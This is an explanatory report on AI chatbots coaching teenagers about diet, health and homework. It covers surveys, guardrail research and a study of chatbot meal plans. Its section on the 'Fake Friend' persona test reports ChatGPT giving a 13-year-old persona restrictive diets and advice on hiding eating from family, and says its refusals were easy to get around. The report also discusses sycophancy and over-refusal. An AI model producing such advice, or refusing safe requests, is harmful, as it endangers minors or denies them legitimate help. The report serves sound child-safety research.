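# AI coaching of young people on health, diet and schoolwork: when the advice becomes unsafe and how to make it safer

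## What AI coaching is and why young people follow it

An AI coach is any AI system that advises a person on how to reach a goal, such as losing weight, recovering from an injury or passing an exam. It may also follow up later. A system can be a coach even if the company behind it doesn't sell it as one. For example, ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, acts as a coach when a student asks it for a revision timetable, but not when the student asks it for a picture.

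When a young person asks a school nurse or a running coach about health or diet, the adult can see who is asking and can ring a parent. A chatbot on a teenager's own phone gives an answer that no adult may ever read. The safety of AI coaching therefore depends partly on the answer and partly on human oversight, meaning that a responsible person can see the advice and change or stop it before the young person follows it, or soon after.

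### Information, plan and instruction

AI coaches give advice at three levels of strength, and a single request can lead to all three. Suppose a 15-year-old girl asks a chatbot how to lose weight. Nearly 48% of teens aged 16 and over had tried to lose weight within the past year, according to research cited by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ in its report on a study of AI-written meal plans.

The chatbot may give her information, meaning general facts. It might explain that teenagers need energy to grow, that sugary drinks add calories without making people feel full, and that doctors judge a teenager's weight against charts for age and sex because the adult cut-offs do not apply. She still has to decide what, if anything, to do.

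She then types in her height and weight and asks what she should eat. The chatbot writes her a personal plan with seven days of menus, a daily calorie total and three runs a week. The calorie total sets her energy deficit, which is how many fewer kilocalories she eats than she uses each day. Before setting that total, a dietitian would want to know whether she is overweight at all, how fast she is growing and how much sport she does. The dietitian would also ask about disordered eating, which means harmful eating or weight-control behaviour, whether or not it meets the criteria for an eating disorder.

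On the third evening she tells the chatbot that she has gone over her total and feels dizzy. Whatever it tells her to do next is an instruction, a direction to act now. "Skip breakfast tomorrow" would be a bad instruction. A better one would be "Eat something, and tell your mother you felt dizzy," which includes a hand-off, the point where the AI stops advising and sends the user to a named kind of person or service.

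How strong advice is doesn't determine how dangerous it is. The instruction "Call an ambulance" can save a life, while a list of the lowest-calorie foods, which is only information, can harm a girl who is already starving herself. But the stronger the advice, the more the coach has to find out before giving it, and the less time other people have to catch a mistake. There may be no sign on the screen that the advice is getting stronger, a change that took two more messages in this case.

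### The systems young people use

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions on almost anything. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 and found that 67% had used these chatbots, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. It also found that 75% had come across AI summaries in search results, where a child can get medical advice without choosing to consult an AI, and that 38% had used study apps such as Khanmigo and Gauth AI, which tutor students or help them with problems.

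Companion bots play a character who talks with the user as a friend or partner. In a presentation on AI companions, Michael Robb describes Character.AI, where users chat with fictional people and celebrities, as the most popular among teenagers. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teen suicides. Replika, another companion bot, remembers conversations and lets the user shape its personality. Companions count as coaches whenever they give advice, and one may well suggest a diet to a user who complains about her body.

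Wellness coaches are apps, often linked to a watch or food diary, that use logged steps, sleep and meals to set daily targets. They usually have more data about the user's body than a general chatbot does, but only what the sensors and the user record.

When Common Sense Media asked children which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT, 24% named one of Google's products, and 4% named an educational tool. Most AI coaching of young people therefore probably happens in general-purpose products, and a school that checks only apps with "coach" or "tutor" in the name would miss most of it.

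### How a language model produces advice

Nearly all of these products run on a large language model. Developers first train the model to continue text. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. Developers then train it to answer questions, using example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results.

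When the girl sends her message, the software combines it with the company's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation and sometimes notes saved from past chats. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds of times to produce a page of menus. Many current models work through intermediate steps before answering, search the web or run calculations, which catches many errors. Developers also add guardrails, which are training, filters or rules intended to stop or change unsafe answers. Guardrails that are too strict cause over-refusal, in which the product declines requests it could have answered safely and usefully.

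The model works only from what the girl types, uploads or has allowed the product to store. It cannot examine her or detect that her clothes have become loose since spring, and it has no list of her medicines or past illnesses unless someone supplies her medical record. With schoolwork, it has only the pasted question, without a teacher's knowledge of which method the class learned on Tuesday or which pupil has been copying. Users also leave things out or misstate them. The girl may not mention that her periods have stopped, because she does not connect that with food, or she may claim to be 18.

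An answer often looks complete even when the model is missing a relevant fact. The model can produce a full menu without her medical history, unless its training or the company's instructions lead it to request that history first.

### Why the answer sounds authoritative

People treat polished writing as a sign of competence. That is reasonable with human authors, since someone who writes clearly about iron deficiency has usually studied it. But a language model can write just as clearly and confidently when its facts are wrong. It can say that it is unsure, but it doesn't show doubt in the other ways a person might, such as pausing, frowning or fetching a colleague.

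The plan also mentions the girl's height, her dislike of fish and her football practice on Thursdays. It reads as though someone had assessed her, but she supplied all these details herself. She can also get it within seconds, at midnight, without an appointment. In a June 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI*, US adults also gave convenience and cost among their reasons for asking chatbots about health.

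Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France for *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*. In every country, at least two-thirds described a chatbot they often used as logical, accurate or warm, and about three-quarters or more of the American and French teenagers called it nonjudgmental. Only 35% of the children in the Common Sense Media survey knew that AI cannot tell true things from false ones. That survey item oversimplifies, since a current model with web search corrects many falsehoods, but the result suggests that many children assume the output has already been checked.

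Some young people also find a chatbot easier to approach than a professional. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) describes an Ipsos BVA poll of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. In the poll, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, against 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists. The figures were higher for friends (68%) and parents (61%), according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). But some young people don't have friends or parents available to talk to. A 13-year-old Brazilian boy told Bickham and colleagues, "My parents work a lot and I don't have friends".

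Experience is another reason young people follow the advice. Among the teenagers in Bickham and colleagues' survey who had acted on a chatbot's advice, about 80% in the United States and Brazil and 58% in France said it improved their situation, while at most 4% in any country said it made things worse. Much of that advice was probably good, but these are the users' own judgments, and a crash diet can seem to work for weeks. At least half of those who sought advice had also asked a parent or friend about the same topic, so the chatbot was often one of several sources. Frequent users relied on chatbots most. In the United States, 49% of daily users felt the need to consult one before making decisions, compared with 18% of the rest.

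### How many young people ask

The broadest recent figures come from a survey by the polling company Gallup of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice, 82% had looked up information with it and 33% had used it as a companion. The 68% covers advice of every kind, so it doesn't show how many asked about food, illness or school. It also doesn't imply constant use, since only 20% of respondents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI every day.

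Estimates of how many young people use AI for emotional support vary widely with the wording of the question. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (JAMA Pediatrics, 2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. RAND, which led the research, reports the results in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). It found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier and close to the 19.8% who had received professional counselling. When Pew Research Center asked 13- to 17-year-olds about "emotional support or advice" that same autumn, 12% said they had used AI for it. Common Sense Media asked about discussing feelings or personal problems, and 37% of AI users, or roughly 32% of all the children surveyed,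 said they had done so. A child who had complained to a chatbot about a friend would answer yes to Common Sense Media's question but might well answer no to Pew's.

Among the 19.2%, 63% had told nobody about it, and 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. Both percentages come from only about 200 people, and the users judged for themselves whether the advice helped. RAND cautions that the high score may reflect flattery by chatbots. Flattery is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or give the answer they seem to want.

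For diet and fitness the most specific numbers come from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which surveyed 1,017 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. Avripas, Comperchio and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly 6 in 10 Teens Say Social Media Influenced a Health-Related Decision*, report that 44% had used AI for health information or advice in the past three months. The full answers in NORC's *Spotlight on Health* (2026) show that the published shares for each topic leave out teenagers who chose "rarely":

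| Topic asked about in the past three months | Sometimes or more often | Rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise or physical activity | 33% | 13% |
| Diet or nutrition | 28% | 16% |
| Vitamins, supplements or performance products | 23% | 14% |
| Prescription medicines or injections | 17% | 10% |

Avripas and colleagues found that 57% reported changing a decision about what they ate or took because of social media, but the study did not measure whether AI's answers had the same effect. Common Sense Media, counting any use at all, found that 57% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had sought information or advice about their health or body. The share rose from 42% at ages 9 to 12 to 75% at 16 and 17.

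More young people use AI for homework than for health. Pew found that 54% of US teenagers used chatbots for help with schoolwork in autumn 2025, and Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) found that 70% used AI for it the following August. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap is a poor measure of growth. Murphy's *Is AI Helping Kids Think or Thinking for Them?* (2026) reports that about 6 in 10 of the students who used AI for schoolwork had at some time used it to get an answer directly. Habitual use is less common, but in Bickham and colleagues' survey around a third of American teenagers said they often or almost always used a chatbot to complete an entire assignment.

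Most children would still rather ask a person. In Common Sense Media's survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 23% said they would go to a chatbot first for help with schoolwork, 12% with a question about their health or body, and 5% about their feelings. Among children who use AI daily, 27% would go to a chatbot first about their health or body.

### Six ways the advice fails

A single conversation can contain several of these failures.

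1. The content is wrong, as when a chatbot gives a daily limit for a painkiller that is higher than the one on the packet.
2. The content is right in general but wrong for this person: a calorie target that suits an office worker leaves a 15-year-old swimmer short of energy.
3. The answer leaves out something vital, such as a warning that fainting during a diet calls for a doctor.
4. The system obeys a harmful request, for instance by helping a user hide skipped meals from her parents.
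5. The advice drifts over a long conversation, in steps so small that neither the user nor the guardrails stop a target that both would have rejected on the first day.
6. The coach takes the place of human help or of learning, so that a frightened teenager tells no one, or a student hands in an essay and cannot explain it.

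## Deciding which requests an AI coach should handle alone

An AI coach can answer a request in full, answer it with limits, or hand it off to a person or service. With limits, it might give general facts about food but no calorie target. Developers make this choice when they write a coach's instructions, and parents and schools make it when they decide what a child may use the coach for. The five questions below are a synthesis to help them decide. No medical or educational body has tested them.

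### Five questions to ask of a request

1. How bad is the worst outcome that could realistically follow from a wrong answer?
2. Can the harm be undone?
3. Does the right answer depend on facts the system cannot see, such as a medical history or a school's rules?
4. Can the user check the answer before acting on it?
5. Is the user a minor, or vulnerable for another reason, such as illness, pregnancy or disordered eating?

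If the worst outcome is mild and easy to undo, the coach should answer. If the harm could be serious or lasting, it should answer only if it can get the missing facts by asking or the user can check the answer against something reliable, and even then it should set limits. Otherwise, it should hand off the request. In an emergency, it should hand off before asking any questions.

Age and vulnerability come last because they matter through their effect on the answers to the other questions. Most healthy adults recover from a month on a bad diet, but a 13-year-old may lose bone growth that she never fully makes up. A hint about factorising is no riskier for a 13-year-old than for an adult, so extra caution there would only make the tutor worse.

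The table applies the questions to six requests from a 15-year-old.

| Request | Worst outcome, and whether it can be undone | What the system cannot see | Whether she can check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced breakfast | A meal she dislikes; easy to undo unless she has an allergy | Allergies, which the coach can ask about | Yes, against public health guidance | Answer |
| A weight-loss plan | An eating disorder or poor growth; slow to undo, sometimes lasting | Growth, medical history, how she eats now | No | Hand off the plan, but give general information |
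| A painkiller dose | Liver damage or death | Other medicines, health conditions | Yes, with the packet or a pharmacist | Answer with limits |
| Chest pain in sport | Cardiac arrest | Heart rhythm, family history | No | Hand off at once |
| An algebra hint | A wrong answer in homework; easy to undo | The method her class uses | Yes, by putting the result back into the equation | Answer |
| Whether to drop a course | Losing a route to a degree; hard to undo after the deadline | School rules, her reasons and plans | Partly, by asking the school | Answer with limits |

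A dangerous topic doesn't always require a hand-off. Too much paracetamol can destroy the liver, but the limit for each age is printed on the packet. The coach can point a young person to the packet, ask whether they have also taken a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, and send them to a pharmacist if they have a health condition or take other medicines. If they have already gone over the limit, it is an emergency, and the coach should send them to a poison service or the emergency number, even if they feel well.

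If a young player reports chest pain, the AI coach should tell her to stop playing and alert the adult in charge, and to call an ambulance if the pain continues or she feels faint or breathless. It should not list possible causes, because that would delay her getting help. She also needs to see a doctor before she plays again.

Dropping a course is less urgent, and a coach can help a good deal by asking what is going wrong, setting out what she would gain and lose, and drafting questions for the school. It shouldn't tell her to drop the course, because it doesn't know whether a university she hopes to attend requires that course.

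Whether the coach should handle a request alone can change during a conversation. A request for a balanced breakfast becomes part of a weight-loss plan once the young person adds that it must have as few calories as possible, so the coach needs to decide again with each new message, taking the earlier ones into account.

### Finding out who is asking

A coach has four main ways to learn whether a user is young or vulnerable, and each costs the user some privacy.

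The simplest way to learn a user's age is to ask for a date of birth at sign-up. This reveals little personal information, but a child can enter a false year, and a true one helps only if the company uses it. In 2025 researchers opened a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old boy and asked how to get drunk. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that neither his date of birth nor a message giving his sex and weight (50 kg) visibly affected the answers. OpenAI has since begun automatically placing anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 in a separate teen version (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

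The company also gives that version to users its software estimates are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used, including the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the safer version. Estimation can catch children who lie about their age, but it requires the company to analyse adults' behaviour too.

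It also misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT has around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI keeps refining the system, and the current rate may be lower. Adults misclassified as teenagers can correct the error, but they may have to submit an official ID or a selfie video to an outside company, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

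Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, argues for compulsory checks, but Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts age verification among the ineffective measures that lawmakers are copying from social media. An ID check would settle most doubts about age, but everyone would have to provide a document or a face scan, even for help with algebra. It also wouldn't screen out vulnerable adults, such as a 19-year-old with anorexia.

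Parental accounts bring in an adult who knows the child. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) reports that both the teenager and the parent have to opt in to ChatGPT's version. Parents can then set hours when the chatbot is unavailable. They also receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, and OpenAI is adding alerts for eating disorders. The teenager gives up some privacy, and one who fears her parents' reaction may refuse to link accounts or move to another product. These accounts therefore probably miss many of the young people with the least support at home.

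The conversation often contains better clues. A user may mention her year group, a fear of eating in front of people or periods that have stopped. Such clues can reveal vulnerability at any age, but they can also mislead, since a mother may be asking about her daughter. The harm to privacy is greatest if the company stores its guesses about a user's health or family. A coach can avoid much of that harm by using the clues for the current answer and then discarding them. When age would change the answer, the coach can also ask the user's age.

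### What the "Fake Friend" test found

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, is a persona test, in which researchers write to a chatbot as invented users. The campaign group registered three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. Researchers sent ChatGPT 20 prepared prompts from each account and followed up on some of its suggestions, for up to two hours per account. Sophie's account received a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes and advice on hiding her eating habits from her family within 25. ChatGPT refused some requests, but the researchers found its refusals easy to get around.

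To measure how often the model gave harmful answers, the group sent it each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface programmers use to reach a model directly. The group judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful because they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. Almost half of these also suggested a way to continue, such as a further personalised plan.

The 53% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary teenager would get a harmful answer. Most of the prompts asked about dangerous behaviour, and some asked for help in concealing it. GPT-4o also had no registered age to go on, because the 1,200 responses did not come from the accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The group's own researchers labelled the responses. A second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements, but *Fake Friend* describes no check by anyone outside the group, which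 campaigns for regulation of AI companies.

The conversations from the teenage accounts are stronger evidence of how ChatGPT treated a user who had given her age as 13. In those conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful response. Only 36 prompts ever led to one through the API, even with 20 attempts at each. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the chat product may have made ChatGPT more compliant. The researchers' persistence after refusals may also explain part of the difference.

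The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges. O'Brien and Ortutay report that ChatGPT usually warned against the risky activity and often gave a crisis hotline, then supplied the detailed plan anyway. OpenAI did not directly address the findings, but said it was still working on how the chatbot responds in sensitive situations and on better detection of distress.

ChatGPT now runs on newer models and has a teen version, so the 53% figure doesn't measure its current behaviour. The child-safety experts in Bonifacic (2026), *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, want OpenAI to prove first that it can be trusted. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the teen version handles extreme beauty standards and unhealthy dieting more cautiously, but that its safeguards cannot guarantee an appropriate answer every time.

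### Guardrails built for teenagers

Researchers have built guardrails that look for risks specific to young users and act at different points in a conversation. The results suggest methods that an AI diet or study coach could use.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built YouthSafe, a model that reads one exchange at a time and marks it safe or unsafe, with a category of risk. They collected 344 conversations that 15 Americans aged 13 to 21 had chosen to share, split them into single exchanges, and labelled each for risks such as manipulation, self-harm and inappropriate advice. They then added exchanges written by language models to cover rarer risks, which brought the total to 12,449, and trained YouthSafe on most of them.

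In a test on 2,921 exchanges, YouthSafe caught 89% of the risky ones, and 88% of its flags were correct. OpenAI's general moderation tool caught only 5% of the risky ones. For misinformation and inappropriate advice, the category closest to coaching, YouthSafe missed 4% and OpenAI's tool missed 99%. Part of the gap is because YouthSafe was trained to detect the risks on the researchers' own list, and OpenAI's tool was not.

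The test also overstates how often YouthSafe's flags would be correct in real use, because about 63% of the test exchanges were risky, compared with 23% in the real conversations. If YouthSafe made errors at the same rates on a mix like the real one, only about 56% of its flags would be correct. YouthSafe judges each exchange separately, so it can miss a diet that becomes stricter over ten messages. Yu and colleagues found that it also overlooked some quiet signs of distress, such as a teenager's passing mention of being bullied.

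CR4T, short for Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers, repairs answers after a model has written them. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, designed it to work in four steps:

1. A small classifier assigns the user's message to one of five areas of risk, such as self-harm or substance use.
2. The chatbot's model drafts an answer.
3. Detectors check whether the draft is unsafe or a refusal. A draft that is neither goes to the user unchanged.
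4. A language model rewrites any other draft under rules for that area of risk. For a question about alcohol, it removes advice on amounts or concealment, and adds health information and a suggestion of where to find support.

An and colleagues gave 513 prompts to each of four models. Of the 2,052 answers, 262 counted as failures, including 237 refusals. CR4T turned 67.6% of the failures into safe, responsive answers. Across all answers, the unsafe share fell from 1.22% to 0.39% and refusals fell from 11.65% to 3.75%. CR4T repaired 96% of one model's failures but 34% of another's.

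Those numbers exaggerate how much bigger a problem refusal is than unsafe advice. CR4T's evaluation used Llama Guard, a general safety filter, to identify unsafe answers. A version of the same filter caught only 8% of the risky exchanges in the YouthSafe test, so the evaluation may have missed many unsafe answers. It also counted every refusal as a failure, including any that were appropriate. No teenagers took part, and none of the five areas of risk covers dieting.

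*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that acts before the model answers. One component builds a profile of the user from the conversation, including age, school level, family situation and current mood. A second uses the latest message and the profile to search a list of 36 known risks, then reads the whole conversation to decide which apply. If any do, a third rewrites the request to remove its harmful assumption and adds guidance for the model that will answer. For example, a request to lose weight fast before a party might reach the model as a question about feeling comfortable there, with guidance to avoid calorie targets.

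Tan and colleagues tested SaplingGuard with nine models on 276 invented conversations, each with three user messages. It cut the share of harmful responses from 17.10% to 5.27%. Without it, the share rose from 9.65% after the first message to 23.23% after the third. SaplingGuard reduced that last figure to 5.17%. This is good evidence that a safeguard should read the earlier dialogue, though the conversations were short and artificial. The researchers left for later work the question of how much SaplingGuard reduces the models' usefulness.

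The case for keeping a profile is weaker. When the researchers removed it in a test with one model, harmful responses rose from 5.27% to 6.64%, still far below that model's unguarded rate of about 18%. Removing it had a larger effect by the third message, raising the rate from 3.91% to 7.61%. For body image, the profile improved the search for relevant risks by only 4 percentage points. A diet coach could therefore get most of the protection by reading the current conversation, without keeping a record of a teenager's family and personality.

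### Why safer answers for everyone can beat refusing a few

Suppose a coach uses a detector to look for disordered eating among users who ask for diet help. The rates below are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear. Of 1,000 teenagers who ask, 50 have disordered eating. The detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
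| Disordered eating | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No disordered eating | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are correct. Teenagers without disordered eating greatly outnumber those with it, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags. If the coach refuses everyone flagged, it turns away 95 teenagers who don't have disordered eating and 40 who do, perhaps just after they first told anyone about the problem. The 10 whom the detector misses get an ordinary weight-loss plan with a daily energy deficit, which could seriously harm them.

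Making the detector more sensitive only partly helps. Suppose it now catches 90% of true cases but wrongly flags 20% of the others. It would miss 5 teenagers instead of 10, but it would flag 235, of whom 190 don't have disordered eating.

The coach could instead give all 1,000 teenagers a safer first answer that describes regular meals and enough food for growth and sport, leaves out calorie targets and weight goals, and suggests a doctor or school nurse who can judge whether weight loss makes sense. The 10 teenagers the detector missed would not be given a calorie deficit to follow, and the 95 flagged by mistake would lose nothing. The detector would still be useful, because a flag could prompt a gentle question or a more direct hand-off, and a mistaken flag would lead to just one unnecessary question.

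Under this policy, some of the 855 unflagged teenagers who might have used a personal plan safely will have to see someone to get one. A few of them will have a medical reason to lose weight and a long wait for an appointment. The policy is still usually reasonable for minors, because even if the coach correctly guesses that a girl has no eating disorder, it doesn't know whether she should lose weight.

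Applying a safeguard to every answer can increase refusals. In CR4T, when An and colleagues had a model rewrite every answer, including the good ones, 9.11% of the results were refusals, compared with 3.75% when it rewrote only the failures. For one model, rewriting everything raised refusals from 17% to 25%. A safer default should therefore shape the first answer only for a few risky kinds of request. Sending every algebra hint through a second model would add delay and might make the hint worse.

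### The case for answering more

Dietitians, doctors and tutors are scarce, and many families cannot afford them or wait months to see one. A teenager with no one else to ask may turn from a chatbot to a video by someone selling supplements. NORC's survey found that social media already influences what many teenagers eat or take. On this view, refusing to answer can do harm, even though counts of unsafe responses don't include refusals.

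An and colleagues make a similar argument about emotional conversations, where a flat refusal can end a young person's attempt to get help. Ambrose applies the argument to policy, favouring parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms over rules that cut children off from useful tools. Neither work shows where teenagers go after a chatbot refuses them. Over-refusal could plausibly send them to worse sources, but researchers would have to follow refused users to find out how often it does.

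A shortage of tutors and dietitians is a strong reason for an AI coach to answer low-risk questions generously. A student without a tutor should get as many algebra hints as she wants, and a boy whose family has never seen a dietitian should get a full answer about breakfast. The shortage is a weaker reason to give a minor a personal calorie deficit, because families without a dietitian have none to notice if the target is too low.

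A shortage of professionals also affects which referrals are useful. Telling a teenager to see a dietitian is little better than refusing to help if the nearest one has a four-month waiting list. An AI coach can suggest help she can get this week, such as a school nurse, a pharmacist or a free helpline, and offer to help her write the first message. It can also keep answering her questions about ordinary meals while she waits.

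## Meal plans and exercise programmes

A meal plan sets what a person eats and how much. An exercise programme sets the type of exercise, how often to do it, how hard and for how long. A teenager's food has to supply enough energy for sport and other exercise, as well as for growth, daily movement and the body's needs at rest. A teenager who eats too little for all of that may grow less or build weaker bones, and a girl's periods may stop.

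An AI coach writing a meal plan can pursue the wrong goal, such as weight loss for a teenager who should not be losing weight. It can set the wrong target, such as too few calories a day. It can also make arithmetic errors, so that the menus don't add up to the target. Better models can fix the arithmetic, but choosing the right goal and target requires facts that a teenager's message often leaves out.

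### Five chatbots and four invented teenagers

The most direct test of AI meal plans for teenagers comes from Turkey. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (March 2026), Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal compared plans from five free chatbots with a dietitian's. They used ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1, Bing Chat and Perplexity in October 2025.

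The researchers wrote to each chatbot as four invented 15-year-olds. The two boys were 170 cm tall and weighed 73 kg and 89 kg. The two girls were 162 cm tall and weighed 67 kg and 80 kg. By the growth charts for their age, the lighter boy and girl were overweight and the heavier two had obesity. In each prompt, written in Turkish, the researchers gave the user's age, sex, height and weight and asked for a three-day weight-loss plan with portions in grams or millilitres, using foods that are easy to find in Turkey. They left out a calorie target so that the prompts would sound like a real teenager's.

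All five chatbots produced a plan for each of the four profiles, for a total of 60 daily plans. A dietitian who specialises in children and adolescents wrote a one-day reference plan for each profile, and the team analysed every menu with the same nutrition software.

| | Dietitian's plans | Chatbots' plans | Average difference per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | | | 695 kcal less |
| Carbohydrate | 44–46% of energy | 32–36% | 115 g less |
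| Fat | 36–37% of energy | 41.5–44.5% | 16 g less |
| Protein | 18–20% of energy | 21.5–24% | 20 g less |

Individual plans varied widely. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from 82 kcal above the dietitian's plan to 1,473 kcal below it. Vitamin and mineral content also varied between chatbots, and no chatbot stayed close to the dietitian's plan on every nutrient.

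The chatbots' plans contained less fat, protein and carbohydrate than the dietitian's. Fat and protein made up a larger share of the calories only because carbohydrate had fallen so far. The missing 115 g of carbohydrate account for about 460 kcal of the 695 kcal shortfall. Bilen and colleagues' discussion wrongly describes the 19.9 g difference in protein as an increase. Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* also describes the plans as recommending too much protein and fat. A parent who read that and cut the protein in a teenager's plan would make the shortfall larger.

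Bilen and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the low-carbohydrate pattern from weight-loss advice online. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### How much of the gap comes from the request

The goal in every prompt was weight loss, but the dietitian restricted energy for only two of the four teenagers. These two had obesity, and the dietitian cut 500 kcal a day, aiming for a loss of about half a kilogram a week. The dietitian made no cut for the boy and girl who were overweight because the guidance for them was to hold weight steady or slow its rise.

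Following an ordinary request to lose weight could explain about a third of the 695 kcal gap. If a chatbot had copied the dietitian's method exactly but subtracted 500 kcal for everyone, because everyone had asked to lose weight, its plans would have matched the reference for the two teenagers with obesity and fallen 500 kcal short for the other two, an average gap of 250 kcal. The other 445 kcal must come from a lower starting point, a deeper cut or menus that don't add up. Bilen and colleagues do not report the chatbots' daily calorie targets, so their results can't separate these causes.

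Even for the two overweight teenagers, the chatbots were wrong to write a menu straight away. A dietitian would have questioned the goal first.

### How the choice of weight moves the target

The dietitian's own targets assume a day with little exercise, which a reader could easily miss. The dietitian first estimated the energy the body uses at rest, which is 17.5 × weight in kilograms + 651 for boys and 12.2 × weight + 746 for girls. The dietitian then multiplied the result by 1.55 to account for that level of activity, and added 2 kcal for each gram of expected daily weight gain to cover growth. For a boy gaining 5 kg a year, the growth allowance would be about 27 kcal a day.

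The formula needs a weight, and for a heavy teenager there are two candidates. One is his actual weight. The other is a typical weight for his age and height, which the dietitian used for the two overweight teenagers. The paper does not state which of them the dietitian used for the two with obesity. For the 89 kg boy, whose typical weight would be around 57.5 kg, the choice changes the target a great deal:

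| Step, in kcal a day | Actual weight (89 kg) | Typical weight (57.5 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used at rest | 2,209 | 1,657 |
| Multiplied by 1.55 | 3,423 | 2,569 |
| Minus 500 for weight loss | 2,923 | 2,069 |

Before the growth allowance, the two targets differ by about 855 kcal, which is more than the main gap the study reported. A chatbot menu of 2,000 kcal would seem about right by one target and far too low by the other. Neither target is plainly wrong. The one based on actual weight tends to be too high, because fat tissue uses less energy than muscle, while the one based on a typical weight ignores the extra energy a heavier body needs to function and move.

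The study's other figures suggest that the dietitian used the typical weight. If she or he did so for all four teenagers (with about 52.5 kg for the girls), the reference plans averaged about 2,110 kcal and the chatbots' plans about 1,410. With a shortfall of 115 g of carbohydrate, the chatbots' plans would then get 34% of their energy from carbohydrate, which is in the middle of the reported range. Using actual weight for the two teenagers with obesity gives averages of about 2,450 and 1,760 kcal, and a carbohydrate share at the very top of that range. This is a rough check on rounded numbers, so it can't establish which weight the dietitian used.

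But the chatbots' menus were very low in calories under either assumption. At the four teenagers' actual weights, the same formula gives an average resting energy use of about 1,860 kcal, which is more than both estimates of what the menus provided. The formula tends to overestimate for heavy people, but even so, a 15-year-old should not eat that little without medical supervision.

The dietitian's "no cut" for the overweight boy also reduced his calories in effect, because his needs were calculated from 57.5 kg instead of his actual 73 kg. This lowers the formula's estimate of the energy he uses by about 420 kcal. A chatbot plan that falls below that reference is therefore a deeper cut than the comparison suggests.

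Energy needs also depend on activity. If the 89 kg boy trained on most days, a multiplier of about 1.75 would suit him better than 1.55, and his needs at his actual weight would rise by around 440 kcal. The prompts asked for a diet and didn't mention sport, so a chatbot had to ask about it or guess.

One dietitian wrote the reference without a second opinion, and its fat content was slightly above the 35% ceiling in the guidelines it followed. The statistical analysis also treats the 60 daily plans as independent, although three days from one chatbot for one teenager are likely to resemble each other. The true average gap is therefore less certain than the published range of 595 to 796 kcal implies, but the study is still good evidence that these chatbots gave growing teenagers too little food.

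### What newer models are likely to fix

Newer models have replaced the ones Bilen and colleagues tested, and nobody appears to have published a retest of the same prompts. Studies of other diets give some idea of which errors persist.

*An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, published in July 2026, is evidence that the shortfall is not limited to users who ask to lose weight. Menus from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot with energy targets of 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kcal almost always fell short. Depending on the target, between 63% and 94% of menus missed it by more than 10%. A teenage athlete who asks for 3,000 kcal a day could therefore receive a menu with much less and not know it.

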